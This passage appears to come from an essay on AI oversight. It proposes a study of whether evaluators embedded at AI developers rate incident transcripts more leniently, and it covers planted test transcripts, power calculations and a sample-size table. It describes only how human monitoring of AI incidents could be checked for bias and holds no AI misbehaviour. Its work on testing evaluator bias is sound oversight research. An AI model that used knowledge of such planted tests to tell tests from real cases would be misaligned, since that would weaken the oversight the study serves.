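People behave better when they know that someone is testing them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, which slip test cases into routine work so that examiners can't tell them from real ones. An embedded evaluator might then rate a planted transcript among 30 real ones. Somebody at the developer and somebody at the evaluator's own organisation would have to know which transcripts were planted, to stop a false alarm from reaching the board or the published report.

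A third group could work remotely with the same permissions as the embedded group. If they were as lenient as the evaluators in the office, the bias would come from insider status itself. Developers could avoid much of the bias by offering remote access if the third group were instead as strict as the outside group. But adding this group would make the study 50% larger, and size is the main obstacle.

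### How many evaluators it would take

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For a comparison of two groups in which each person gives one rating, and which looks for a difference in either direction, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The average favouritism in the meta-analysis of cooperation experiments was d = 0.32, which would take 154 people per group. For the 0.19 found when people didn't depend on one another, it would take 435.

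That makes 308 or 870 evaluators altogether. METR had about 35 employees in September, and its team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI have six people each. If Apollo's six and six outsiders each rated one incident, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.32 would be under 10%, so finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that there was no effect.

A study needs far fewer evaluators if each one rates many transcripts. Ratings vary partly because some evaluators are consistently stricter than others, and partly because of noise that differs from one transcript to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that lasting differences in strictness account for 30% of the variance. If each evaluator rates 40 transcripts, most of the noise averages out, and the variance of an evaluator's average rating falls to 0.3 + 0.7/40, or about 32% of the variance of a single rating.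 The study then needs about 32% as many evaluators as it would if each rated only one transcript. But rating a thousand transcripts each would hardly improve on 40, because the differences in strictness would remain.

Every evaluator can rate one set of 40 transcripts before the placements begin and a matched set some weeks later. The researchers then compare how much each evaluator's ratings have changed, so consistent differences in strictness between evaluators no longer add to the spread. Strictness also drifts for reasons unrelated to embedding, so the table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.8 between evaluators' strictness in the two rounds.

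| Design | People per group, d = 0.32 | People per group, d = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| One rating each | 154 | 435 |
| 40 transcripts each | 49 | 139 |
| 40 before and 40 after | 24 | 68 |

The last row is probably too optimistic. Members of an embedded team share an office and talk about their work, so their ratings will tend to converge. If 10% of the variance in how much people change came from the team they were in, a study with teams of six would need 36 people instead of 24. Those teams should also work at several developers, since the result might otherwise reflect one unusually friendly developer.

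Finding 36 embedded evaluators at once is still impossible, but the study could recruit them gradually. Whenever an evaluation group had two suitable people for one place, it could draw lots to decide who would be embedded and who would work outside. Both would rate transcripts before and after these assignments. If a dozen people a year entered placements this way, the embedded group would reach 36 in three years. The evaluation groups would need to agree on the transcripts and the severity ratings before the first draw, and keep both secret from everyone who might later take part.
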